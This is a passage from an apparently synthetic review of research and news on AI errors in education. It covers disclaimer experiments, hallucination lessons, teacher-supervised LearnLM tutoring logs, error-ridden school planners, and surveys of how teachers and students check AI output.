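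Students who saw disclaimers lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for the others (*p* = 0.06). They also changed slightly fewer options, 1.04 on average compared with 1.26 (*p* = 0.19). Both differences are in the direction expected if the warning helped, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Bo and colleagues write that disclaimers improved performance, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. They recommend disclaimers as a low-effort measure, but think the effect may wear off.

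This result is about whether students avoided wrong answers. A student who kept a correct answer may have spotted the tutor's mistake or just been reluctant to change her mind. The researchers did not plan the errors, so they could not count how many each student encountered and noticed.

The experiment also varied what students read before they used the tutor. Some read the researchers' full instructions to the model, some read a short summary of its goals and restrictions, and some read an unrelated text. This did not affect their marks, but students who read the full instructions gained less unjustified confidence in their revised answers than those who read the unrelated text. Reading the instructions may have made them a little less sure of the tutor's answers.

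### What later tests of disclaimers add

A later randomised trial found that a warning had no effect on decisions. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the screen showed an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. One group saw a prominent warning that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." and the other group did not. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9 per cent of cases with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it.

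This result is quite uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3 per cent of unwarned students change their diagnosis, this interval is compatible with about 8 to 32 per cent of warned students doing so. The researchers also made every case fit both diagnoses, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The trial therefore measures how readily students take advice, which is related to avoiding wrong answers but not the same.

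The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The medical students gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people typically give advice in such experiments, so there was little excess trust for a warning to reduce. Students in the database course relied on the AI more, so a warning had more room to change their behaviour. Of those who saw no disclaimer, 64 per cent changed at least one option after talking to the tutor, compared with 58 per cent of those who saw one. The warnings also differed, as the database tutor's disclaimer was part of its reply and often suggested an action, whereas the medical students saw a standard notice.

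Standard notices may be easy to overlook. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers on advice about finance, health and AI, asked people how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For AI content, the average rating was 3.11 with a disclaimer banner at the top and 3.12 without a disclaimer. Some participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information. These self-reports don't show whether anyone caught an error, but the comments suggest how a warning could backfire.

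In all three experiments with students, warnings seem to have changed how they used the system more than what they answered. The Tokyo students asked for more hints, and the database students wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words rather than 22. Among the medical students who kept their diagnosis, 60 per cent of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 per cent of the others, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Extra engagement could help learning over a term, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

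### Warnings that describe the fault

A warning can also describe what is wrong with a particular response. Zhu, Chang and Kuik (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, tried this in a pilot with 18 people, who answered 18 multiple-choice questions on American history with the help of prepared AI responses. Six responses were correct, six contained subtle errors or biased wording, and six contained errors the researchers considered clearly detectable. One group saw no warning, another saw the same standard ChatGPT notice as the medical students, and the third saw a warning generated from the specific problem in the response.

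| Warning | Correct response | Subtle error | Clear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard notice | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Description of the problem | 100% | 89% | 81% |

On the 12 questions with faulty responses, participants answered about 60 per cent correctly with no warning, 75 per cent with the standard notice and 85 per cent with the specific one. Zhu and colleagues report that the difference between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.006). But the percentages imply only about six people per group, so one or two who knew a lot of history could account for a good part of the difference. The apparent benefit of the standard notice is especially uncertain because the much larger medical trial found none.

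Participants in every group did worse on the supposedly clear errors than on the subtle ones. Perhaps the questions with clear errors were harder, or the researchers misjudged which errors people would notice, an easy mistake for an expert who already knows the answer.

The specific warnings also raise a practical problem, because a program that can identify an error well enough to describe it could correct the reply instead. One participant complained, "I just want the correct answer." Specific warnings seem most useful when a program can detect a conflict but can't resolve it, such as when a reply and the textbook give different dates. A warning that names both dates would direct the pupil to the single fact in doubt.

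None of the experiments described here measured how many errors learners caught when shown confidence scores, coloured passages or source links. The closest is Chen and colleagues' experiment with tutors and non-tutors, in which highlighting had no clear effect on accuracy. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a way to estimate a model's uncertainty about individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. It advises designers to avoid visual conventions that suggest this, though the advice is untested with learners.

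### Teaching students to check

Schools can also teach students how AI errors arise and how to check for them. In June 2025, Li, Liu and colleagues gave a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on hallucinations during a summer course for high-school students. It covered why models lack recent information, invent plausible citations and tend to agree with users, and how to check their output against other sources. The study had nineteen participants and no comparison group.

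Before the lesson, all 19 students agreed that language models can produce false information. Even so, eight of them neither checked the chatbot's answers about current events nor used another source instead. These students would have learned nothing new from a notice that AI can make mistakes.

The students did two tasks before the lesson and similar ones afterwards. In the first task, they answered factual questions about recent events, such as whether Beyoncé's latest tour had come to Chicago. Ten students got every question right before the lesson and 18 did afterwards. Students turned to the provided chatbot first for 42 per cent of questions before the lesson and 16 per cent afterwards.

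Part of this improvement may come from the test, which had four questions before the lesson and only two afterwards, making a perfect score easier to get. A student with a 75 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would get both later questions right 56 per cent of the time without having improved. The class had also gone over the answers to the first set, and four students said they switched to an internet search because the chatbot had misled them. Students may have learned as much from these experiences as from the lesson.

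The second task was to find ten links supporting one side of a debate. Before the lesson, seven students submitted at least one source that did not exist, and afterwards four did. Understanding improved far more than behaviour, with the number of students who could describe how models come to invent citations rising from 3 to 18. Three of the four students who still submitted invented sources had checked their answers in the first task, so they knew how to check but did not do it consistently.

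Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to effort. Searching for one fact takes about as long as asking a chatbot, but opening ten links is tedious. Students also got no feedback on their first set of links. A teacher could ask for three sources instead of ten and show students which of their links were invented, but the study did not test this. It measured students' checking and answer quality immediately after the lesson, so it does not show how long the habits lasted or whether they affected learning in other subjects.

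Training can also raise confidence without evidence that it improves error detection. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which trainee hospital doctors compared AI outputs about a fictional patient. The share who felt confident appraising AI output rose from 60.4 to 79.5 per cent, but the surveys did not test whether they could find an error. In the earlier physics survey, students' self-ratings were a poor guide to whether they detected errors.

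AI errors may mislead people even after long training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the suggestions, and the group with flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Untrained physicians, whom the trial did not include, might have done worse.

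## Records from classrooms: supervised trials, edits and failures

When teachers and tutors check material that pupils are about to use, they leave evidence that experiments can't supply. Software logs the drafts they edit, course files show later corrections to answer keys, and parents complain when the checking fails. But these records don't include errors that nobody noticed.

### Tutors who approved every message

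The most detailed log comes from a trial of LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching. Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform, ran the trial in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025 and reported it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. The 165 pupils were aged 13 to 15, and 74 of them could get live tutoring. When one of those 74 got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a tutor, chosen at random. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers. In supervised chats, the tutor approved, edited or replaced each of LearnLM's drafts before the pupil saw anything.

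Tutors approved 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4 per cent) without any change. They altered about 73 more by only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji, so 76.4 per cent were unchanged or nearly unchanged. Half of the edits changed 59 characters or more. Pacing was the most common reason for an edit (44 per cent), because LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 34 per cent of edits improved factual or contextual clarity, and 20 per cent adjusted the tone.

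A review after the trial found factual errors in five drafts. The supervising tutor had changed all five before sending them.

| Fault in the draft | Tutor's change | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave 2 as the pupil's answer for the highest common factor of 6 and 9 | Changed 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Included the Chinese word for "triangle" | Deleted it | 3 |
| Asked for "three numbers" | Changed "three" to "two" | 4 |
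| Gave the pupil's answer as "Certain" | Changed it to "Impossible" | 9 |
| Gave the value of the pupil's answer as 0.3 | Changed it to 0.5 and rewrote the question that followed | 59 |

The stray Chinese word is hardly a factual error. Three of the other drafts seem to have misreported the pupil's answer, a mistake that pupils are well placed to notice. None of the five explained a mathematical idea wrongly. One reason may be that the prompt gave LearnLM an explanation of the correct answer and of the misconception behind the pupil's mistake. A chatbot that answers open questions in history has no such explanation to work from. The researchers say the trial is limited evidence for subjects that depend on interpretation.

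The first row also shows that an edit's size is a poor guide to its importance. Changing a 2 to a 3 alters only one character, so this draft is among the 76.4 per cent that tutors sent with little or no change.

### Why five may be too low

Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, first sorted the edits by apparent purpose. Two researchers refined its categories, two expert tutors checked every pair of original and edited messages, and a researcher then rechecked the decisions. Tutors flagged factual errors during the review. But the detailed review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so it excluded any errors that tutors overlooked in the drafts they approved. The published error rate of 0.1 per cent is the number of errors found in those 926 drafts divided by the total of 3,617 drafts.

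Plain errors were probably still rare, even allowing for those the tutors missed. If the tutors caught only one error in four, the true total would be about 20, or 0.6 per cent of drafts. To match the 7 per cent that Herklotz and colleagues found in feedback on the Munich statistics exam, the drafts would have had to contain about 250 errors, with the tutors missing 98 per cent of them.

The definition of an error makes a larger difference. The Munich audit counted anything that might confuse or mislead a student. The tutors made about 311 edits for factual or contextual clarity, affecting nearly 9 per cent of all drafts. In one draft, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor replaced this with a question about how many students were in the class. A Munich reviewer might well have counted the draft as confusing, although nothing in it was false.

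A random check of approved drafts, like the one described for green items, would have reduced the uncertainty. But even if an independent reader had checked 300 of the 2,691 approved drafts and found no errors, the full set could still have contained up to 27 errors, more than five times as many as the review found.

### Safe under supervision, or because of it

The trial is good evidence that LearnLM did little harm to pupils while tutors read every message. The review found no harmful content, and pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor alone. After a supervised LearnLM chat, 93.0 per cent of pupils corrected their mistake, compared with 91.2 per cent after a chat with a human tutor. They also answered the first question of the next topic correctly more often (66.2 per cent compared with 60.7), although the interval for that difference, −1.4 to 12.4 points, includes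 zero.

The trial is much weaker evidence that supervision made the system safe. No group of pupils received LearnLM's messages without a tutor reading them first, so the supervised chats have no comparison group. The records show that tutors made five corrections for factual accuracy. They contributed far more to pacing and tone, and some of the learning results may depend on that.

Readers also can't tell from the log how LearnLM would have done alone, because each draft responded to a conversation that a tutor had already been correcting. If the tutor hadn't edited the draft that asked the pupil who chose "Impossible" why they chose "Certain", the next few messages might have gone wrong as well.

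Researchers could measure the tutors' checking without exposing pupils to errors. The platform could occasionally insert a faulty draft and, if the tutor approved it, hold it back and ask the tutor to look again. The share of these faulty drafts that tutors approved would be their miss rate. Researchers could usefully compare this rate across workloads, because 14 of the 17 tutors named supporting several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature, and tutors have less time for each draft when they have more chats open.

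The pupils provided little second check on the messages. Their screens looked the same whether a human or LearnLM had drafted a message, and LearnLM was prompted not to reveal that it was a bot. The consent process had explained that tutors might use AI support, but pupils could not tell which messages to treat with more caution.

Reading every message takes a lot of staff time, so some products let teachers monitor chats instead. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot of one such product, Colleague AI Classroom, with 21 teachers and more than 600 students in Washington State. Teachers could try a chat beforehand, join a student's conversation and read summaries of what the class had asked. They also made the final decisions on grades.

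With 15 to 33 students in a class, a teacher can follow only a few chats live. A summary of common questions and misconceptions may not help much with catching errors, since a student who believes a false statement has no reason to ask about it. The pilot relied on teachers' reports and usage logs, not classroom observation, so it can't show how many errors students accepted. It does suggest looking for them in mathematics and earth science, where results were more mixed because the AI had difficulty with diagrams and technical reasoning. AlGhamdi similarly found that most of Claude's wrong comments were on a drawing question.

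### Lesson plans that curators read first

Checking takes less work per class when many classes share the same material. *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) studied a lesson-planning tool in government schools in Karnataka, India, between December 2024 and March 2025. Twenty-three curators reviewed the AI's lesson plans, and 1,043 teachers used the tool, or about 45 teachers per curator. By comparison, the LearnLM trial had one tutor for every four or five pupils who could get live help. A partner organisation paid for the curators' work from charitable grants.

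Each plan went through three stages:

1. A program searched the state textbooks for relevant passages, and a language model drafted the plan from them.
2. Curators reviewed the draft for accuracy, teaching quality and suitability for local classrooms.
3. Teachers received the reviewed plan and adapted it for their own classes.

Dennison and colleagues found the English plans highly reliable, but the Kannada translations needed extensive language editing. Teachers filled gaps in both using their own knowledge and that of their colleagues. In any school that teaches in a language with less training data, a careful check of the English version doesn't catch faults that the translation adds.

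Assessment items probably need the most care in translation. A teacher can reword an awkward activity in class, but a pupil answers a test question as written. The invented prime-number item has the options 21, 27, 29 and 31. If a translator chose a word that pupils understood as "odd" instead of "prime", all four options would be right, and a curator who compared the key with the English original would find nothing wrong.

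The tool also included a question-paper generator and a chatbot. These produce material on request, so a curator can't read the chatbot's reply before the teacher does, and the teacher may be the only person who checks a generated question paper. The most sensitive material may therefore get fewer checks than an ordinary lesson plan.

Teachers used the plans partly to meet official paperwork requirements. A teacher who needs a plan for the paperwork may never teach from it, and then has little reason to look for errors such as a wrong date. A count of plans that teachers accepted or downloaded would therefore be weak evidence of how many they had checked.

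### A course that recorded its repairs

The LearnLM log covers errors that tutors caught before release, while a university course in China has a record of errors that people found afterwards. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this course, on the theory of computation, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) in spring 2026. The course replaced lectures with learning sheets, practice problems and a weekly test that students took without AI, notes or books.

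One AI agent, a language model that can search files and run programs, drafted the material from the course textbook. A second agent reviewed it for correctness and scope, and the instructor then revised and approved it. One week, a draft learning sheet contained a plausible but wrong shortcut in a proof. The reviewing agent flagged it, and the revised sheet used a safer argument.

The team kept its files in Git, software that stores every change to a document. This let them count later repairs. Of 273 blocks in the answer keys, 10 (3.7 per cent) needed content repairs after release, such as correcting a proof's logic or adding a missing condition. All ten had passed both the AI reviewer and the instructor. Some of the faults may have been too slight to mislead anyone, but the count also leaves out errors nobody has found yet.

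Two people who check the same material separately can estimate how many errors both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the first reader finds 8 errors and the second finds 6, including 4 of the first reader's 8. If the second reader finds half of all errors, as they did with the first reader's, their 6 imply a total of about 12. Together the readers have found 10, so about 2 remain. The estimate is usually too low, because both readers tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

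AI also marked the students' handwritten tests. A model compared each scanned script with a solution, proposed marks and sent uncertain cases to the instructor. This saves time, but it doesn't flag wrong marks given with high confidence, which were common in the earlier tests of grading confidence.

The scoring rules reduced the effect of marking errors. Each test offered 130 points but students could get credit for at most 100, so a small error made no difference to a student who scored 120. Of 251 scripts, 201 scored at least 100. On the other 50, every point affected the student's credit. An instructor with little time could check those first, along with any just above 100, where a mistake in the student's favor might have raised the score past the cap.

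Liu and colleagues estimate that an instructor teaching the course again would need 4 to 5 hours a week, compared with 7 to 10 for a traditional version. These are planning figures, not logged hours, and they exclude the system's initial setup.

No one reviewed the explanations that students got from AI chatbots during self-study. Seven of the 18 students who answered a survey said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong. The weekly test offered some protection because it could reveal a misunderstanding within days, but it couldn't show the instructor whether the misunderstanding came from a chatbot, the textbook or the student.

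### The Louisville planner

In August 2026, pupils at Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, received a planner with a map that labelled their state "Venecky" and Illinois "Vitoiis". WDRB's *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* (2026), the first local report, also describes a distorted periodic table and unreadable phases of the moon. One boy spotted the map on the first day of school and joked about it to his mother. She emailed the principal that day but said she never got a reply.

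The school acted on the same day that the district told WDRB, in response to questions, that it had spoken to the school. Administrators warned teachers of a "LOT of mistakes" on 18 pages and told them to have pupils tear out those pages before taking the planners home, but the instruction came too late for at least one family.

The district explained itself more than a week later. According to WDRB's *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda*, the school had designed the planner and the district had printed it for more than $3,000. The district called it an "isolated incident" and said that schools must carefully verify material before sharing it, whether it comes from AI tools, websites or published sources. It did not confirm that anyone had used AI, and it did not answer when WDRB asked which staff had designed the planner. Its statement also doesn't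 identify anyone who checked the planner before printing.

The source of the pictures is also unknown. For *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use to Make Such a Ridiculous Map?*, Novak (2026) asked four chatbots to draw a map of the United States. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude drew accurate maps, but Gemini's was garbled and included a state called "Nontana". Novak suggests that the school may have used Gemini or an obscure product, or that the pictures may have been made a year or so earlier, when such mistakes were more common.

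The case shows that errors visible at a glance can get through design, printing and distribution. It doesn't show that a reviewer looked at the map and trusted it too much, since a simpler explanation is that nobody read those pages. If so, better warnings on the screen would have done little. Automation bias could have affected the Greek teachers who kept a wrong grade, because they had at least seen the evidence against it.

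The district also said that the planner was outside its process for instructional materials. That may explain how the errors got through, but pupils can learn the phases of the moon from a planner as easily as from a textbook. A review process that covers only official curriculum materials will miss posters, planners and worksheets that staff make themselves. A sign-off sheet naming who had read each page would have taken little effort, and the district could have used it afterwards to see whether anyone had checked the map.

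### Houston, and what news reports cannot count

The evidence from Houston is thinner. KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (September 2026) summarised another report without naming it. The classwork included a map with misspelled or invented places, a story in which characters' names changed, and pictures of animals that looked slightly wrong. The radio station's article includes no statement from the school district and no account of who had checked the work.

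It quotes an education consultant who recommends asking the AI to check its own output two or three times. This could catch occasional errors, such as a changed name, but probably not a mistake that the model makes every time. The consultant also says teachers should review the result themselves, which is better advice for content such as a map of Texas.

People who report errors in teaching materials often infer from the errors themselves that AI was involved. The Texas Tribune describes a Colorado school board member who found what she called "robot errors" in Bluebonnet, a Texas reading curriculum, including a map that placed Houston beside the Florida panhandle. She may be right about the cause, but human illustrators make such mistakes too. The evidence of AI use was stronger in an earlier Houston case, where KHOU 11 confirmed that ChatGPT had generated the essay portion of at least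 one classroom quiz, but this does not show that the text contained an error.

News reports can't show how often errors reach pupils, because none of these reports includes the number of AI-written worksheets that schools handed out. The errors that become news are also unusual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that schools hand out 1,000 worksheets with a garbled map and 1,000 with a single wrong date. Parents notice half of the maps and 2 per cent of the dates, and journalists cover 1 per cent of the errors that parents notice. The public would read about five garbled maps and probably no wrong dates, although the two errors were equally common.

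The wrong dates are likely to do more harm than the garbled place names. A pupil who lives in Kentucky won't believe that the state is called Venecky, but may well remember a plausible but wrong date for a battle. To find such errors, a district could collect a week's worksheets from randomly chosen classrooms and have teachers from other schools check them against a textbook.

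## What teachers and learners say they check and want to see

Researchers usually ask teachers how they look for errors in AI-generated material. Worksheets collected from random classrooms would show which errors reached pupils, but not how teachers had tried to find them. According to the National Literacy Trust's *Young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy*, a 2025 UK survey, 58 per cent of teachers had used AI, up from 31 per cent in 2023. Of those who used it at least once a month, 46 per cent had made quizzes or comprehension tests with it.

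### Teachers who want to read the material first

Harvey and colleagues interviewed 23 educators by video call between November 2023 and February 2024. About half were teachers, and most of the others were support staff, counsellors or administrators. Ten had personally noticed a hallucination. Many said they limited the risk by using language models only for fixed material that they could review before students saw it. One said they assumed there would be errors, so "we always double check". Others let students use the models directly but taught them to check facts. The educators worried most about students using a model without a teacher there to correct it, for example at home.

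Noticing a hallucination did not clearly make people more worried. The researchers coded six of the ten who had noticed one as more concerned about hallucinations, compared with five of the other 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the educators felt able to limit the harm through their teaching. They may have been too confident, since the teachers in the Greek grading experiment left about half of an error in place with the evidence in front of them. The sample also leaned towards people with a positive opinion of the technology (14 of the 23).

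### Checking against a textbook

Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, report interviews with 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. Schools there follow prescribed textbooks, and exams test their content. A computer science teacher at a government school used AI to generate a 12-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He still uses AI to write tests but checks the questions against the textbook. At that rate, he would have to generate and read 36 to 48 questions to get 12 that matched. The questions that did not match may all have been factually correct but outside the syllabus.

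Farooq and colleagues found that teachers delegated tasks to AI when they could check the results themselves against a standard outside the model, such as a textbook or marking scheme. Nine of the 13 teachers accepted AI drafts or more substantial help with lesson plans. None accepted AI-drafted learning objectives, because they used the objectives to judge the rest of the plan.

A textbook's content doesn't depend on the model, so a teacher can use it to catch even errors that the model repeats. She still needs to know the subject to find the relevant passage, recognise the same idea in different words and apply it to a new case. If the book defines prime numbers but doesn't list them, a teacher checking the invented prime-number item would have to apply the definition to all four options, not just the key.

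Farooq and colleagues propose that software ask for the textbook and chapter first, then show each question beside the passage it is based on. The teacher would not have to search for the passage, but nobody has tested whether she would catch more errors. She would also depend on the program to choose the right passage, and might not see another page that contradicts the one shown.

Knowing that output comes from a source may also reassure people who don't check it. In *LearnLens* (Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, 2025), two science teachers looked at AI summaries of pupils' answers in a joint interview. They trusted the summaries because these came from the pupils' own work, but were wary of teaching advice that went beyond it. One teacher called the identification of pupils' misconceptions "super helpful", yet GPT-4o had sometimes hallucinated when doing this during development. The researchers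 had improved the prompt before the interview, and the teachers could have compared the summaries with the answers on the same screen.

### When the book, the knowledge or the time is missing

One of the Punjab teachers, who had 17 years' experience, was preparing an unfamiliar topic, differentiation, for the IGCSE, an international school examination. The teacher tried twice to teach it with AI's help and failed, then succeeded by going back to the textbook. The teacher now reads the textbook first and uses AI only after understanding the topic.

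Teachers who know the subject but don't have the syllabus or textbook can still catch a false statement, though they may not notice that a question is too advanced for the course. Teachers who have neither subject knowledge nor these materials can judge only how the content reads. A physics teacher in the study warned that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that a colleague without subject knowledge would pass that content on.

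To catch an error, teachers may also need knowledge from outside the school subject. *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (Aniefuna, 2026) describes a study of seven mathematics teachers who used ChatGPT to adapt problems to their pupils' interests. For a lesson on circles, radius and diameter, the AI suggested Minecraft, a game whose world is made of square blocks. A teacher who understood circles but had never played the game could miss the problem. Some of the teachers were using ChatGPT because they didn't know what their pupils liked.

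Checking also takes time. A government-school teacher in Punjab with classes of 50 to 70 described losing a month of lessons to duties such as polio campaigns and elections. The teacher, whose own use of AI was among the most cautious in the study, predicted that colleagues returning to such a backlog would stop considering whether AI's effects were good or bad. Conditions also differed between schools. The researchers rated institutional support for AI use as a strong theme in interviews with four of the five private-school teachers and none of the six government-school teachers.

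### Repair work that is not error-checking

For *When the prompting stops*, Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson (2025) interviewed 57 teachers at eight schools in Sweden and Australia. These teachers also described a lot of work reviewing, repairing and sometimes completely reworking AI output. The researchers attribute this work to the limits of the tools, not to poor prompting.

Teachers were often judging how a particular class would respond to AI material rather than checking it for false statements, according to Duggan's *Teachers spend 'ironic' amount of time re-working AI material*, a news report that quotes the study at length. A Legal Studies teacher in the Australian state of Victoria complained that AI wrote exam questions with task words that the local exam never uses and missed the particular way Victoria defines the principles of justice. In *Fixing teachers' problems?*, a follow-up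 with Swedish teachers, Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn (2026) argue that such judgements rest on experience and tacit knowledge that no training data can capture.

A teacher may therefore spend an hour reworking a lesson and improve it a great deal without catching any factual errors. Similarly, pacing was the most common reason for an edit in the logs from the LearnLM tutoring trial. Long hours of editing are evidence that AI material needs work, but they don't measure how many errors remain.

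The teachers in the Swedish and Australian study had all used generative AI and felt confident using it. In a blog post about the study, *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (2025), Mishra argues that new teachers may not recognise that anything needs repair. This is plausible and fits the failed IGCSE lesson, but the study did not test it.

### How students say they spot errors

For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil put three open questions to 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university in autumn 2025. They asked for examples of hallucinations, how the students identified them and why the students thought models hallucinate. The answers about identifying hallucinations contained 96 usable comments.

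| How students said they identify hallucinations | Comments (approximate) |
|---|---|
| By impression: the answer seems illogical, off-topic, too long or unsupported | 52 |
| By checking another source, such as lecture slides or a book, or by running the code | 31 |
| By going back to the same model: asking again, or asking for its sources or confidence | 13 |

Some of these students had also said that AI can sound convincing when it is wrong, which is a good reason not to rely on impressions. Students who do will mainly catch answers that clash with what they already expect. Asking again can show that an answer is unstable, but it won't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. One interviewee in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) checked whether different AI responses agreed, which also misses any error the responses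 share.

Students mentioned wrong or invented citations more than any other problem, in nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific faults. Shoufan and Esmaeil think this is probably because citations are easy to check, not because citation errors are the most common. A student can quickly find out that a paper doesn't exist, but may need to know the subject well to find a flaw in an explanation.

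Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed a broader group online in December 2024 and January 2025 for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. The 192 participants were mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and about a quarter were students. Among those who used language models, 38 per cent said they always verified the output, 51 per cent did so selectively and 11 per cent never did. Many checked more carefully when a mistake would matter, for instance in a university essay. The researchers advise people to use their intuition, especially when they can't verify an answer. The survey shows that some people already do this, but it didn't test whether it works.

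### The features people ask for

Dan (2026), in *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration*, surveyed students on an online master's course in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Their most common concern was inaccurate information, so a follow-up survey (53 usable answers) asked what features would address it. Students asked for clickable sources, confidence percentages, visible reasoning, flags on suspect content and a way to report errors. One wanted the system to admit when it couldn't answer. Another objected that features designed to make AI seem trustworthy obscure how it can deceive.

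Ryser and colleagues received similar suggestions. Twenty per cent of their participants wanted answers to cite sources consistently, 16 per cent wanted clear warnings and several wanted a confidence score. Another 18 per cent suggested training or rules for users. Neither study let people try these features, but the experiments and prototypes described earlier give some idea of what the features might do.

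| Request | Results with similar features |
|---|---|
| Links to sources | Users of the HILL prototype liked them, but about half of the addresses failed in early trials |
| Confidence score | Calibrated scores raised adults' accuracy on Wikipedia statements from 68.9 to 72.3 per cent |
| Visible reasoning | Written reasons made tutors follow both right and wrong advice more often |
| Warnings | Results were mixed, and a trial with 186 medical students found no effect on decisions |
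| Way to report errors | Statistics learners who had a report button still reported only about 15 per cent of errors |

Wanting a confidence score doesn't show that it would help anyone find errors. The useful scores in the Wikipedia experiment depended on careful calibration against known answers. One of Dan's students asked for something simpler, a percentage showing how factual the AI "thinks" its answer is. That percentage would be the model's stated confidence, which didn't reliably separate right verdicts from wrong ones in the grading tests. A student who sees 95 per cent beside a wrong explanation may be worse off than one who sees no number.

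The report button can help a company find and correct errors for later users, but learners can report only the errors they notice.

Links to sources probably help only people who open them. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers with references, even invented ones, but lost trust once they checked the references. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a study in which people who could see external search results were better at detecting hallucinations. An interface that displays the evidence may therefore help more than one that only links to it. Showing a question beside its textbook passage is based on the same reasoning.

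Some learners also want to know whether a person has read the material. The student interviewed in Punjab accepted AI wording in feedback if it reflected the teacher's judgement, but rejected feedback that a teacher had pasted in unread. Farooq and colleagues suggest that software draft a short statement of which marking scheme was used and which comments were rewritten, for the teacher to confirm. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials on a university course, recommends labels that disclose the use of AI and name the person who checked the material. Students' accounts suggested that the disclosure prompted them to look more closely. But a checker's name could make students less careful, much as "TRUE" stamps made people more willing to share headlines.

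### Errors that people cannot report

People know what features they would like and can usually remember whether they opened a textbook, but they can't say how many errors they missed. Suppose two students each receive 100 replies from the same chatbot, 10 of them wrong. One notices eight of the errors and the other notices two. If both answer a survey honestly, the second student will seem to have used a more accurate chatbot. She may also say she trusts it more, although she accepted four times as many errors.

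Thirteen of the educators interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had not noticed a hallucination, but they may have missed some or may have encountered none. The same is true of the 18 per cent of users surveyed by Ryser and colleagues who said they had never experienced one. Another participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

Reports of checking are more informative, but people may exaggerate. Some participants told Ryser and colleagues that they always verified output, yet admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), a survey of how students use language models alone and in groups, warns that students may have overstated their checking. Shoufan and Esmaeil's students had a particular reason to overstate theirs, because they answered under their own names on a university platform. A survey can also change the attitudes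 it measures. Ryser and colleagues showed participants an example of a hallucination, and at least two seem to have lost trust in AI as a result.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' self-ratings on questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not predict how well they managed their use of a language model during a science task, or how well they did the task. One questionnaire covered thinking habits in general, which may partly explain the weak link. The study also tested a workshop on AI, which changed students' behaviour more clearly than their self-ratings. A school that evaluated such a workshop only by questionnaire could miss a real improvement.

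Farooq and colleagues recommend recording AI output alongside teachers' edits to measure how much teachers check. Such a log could show that a teacher changed a question or approved it within two seconds, but someone else would still have to read the approved questions to find any errors she missed.
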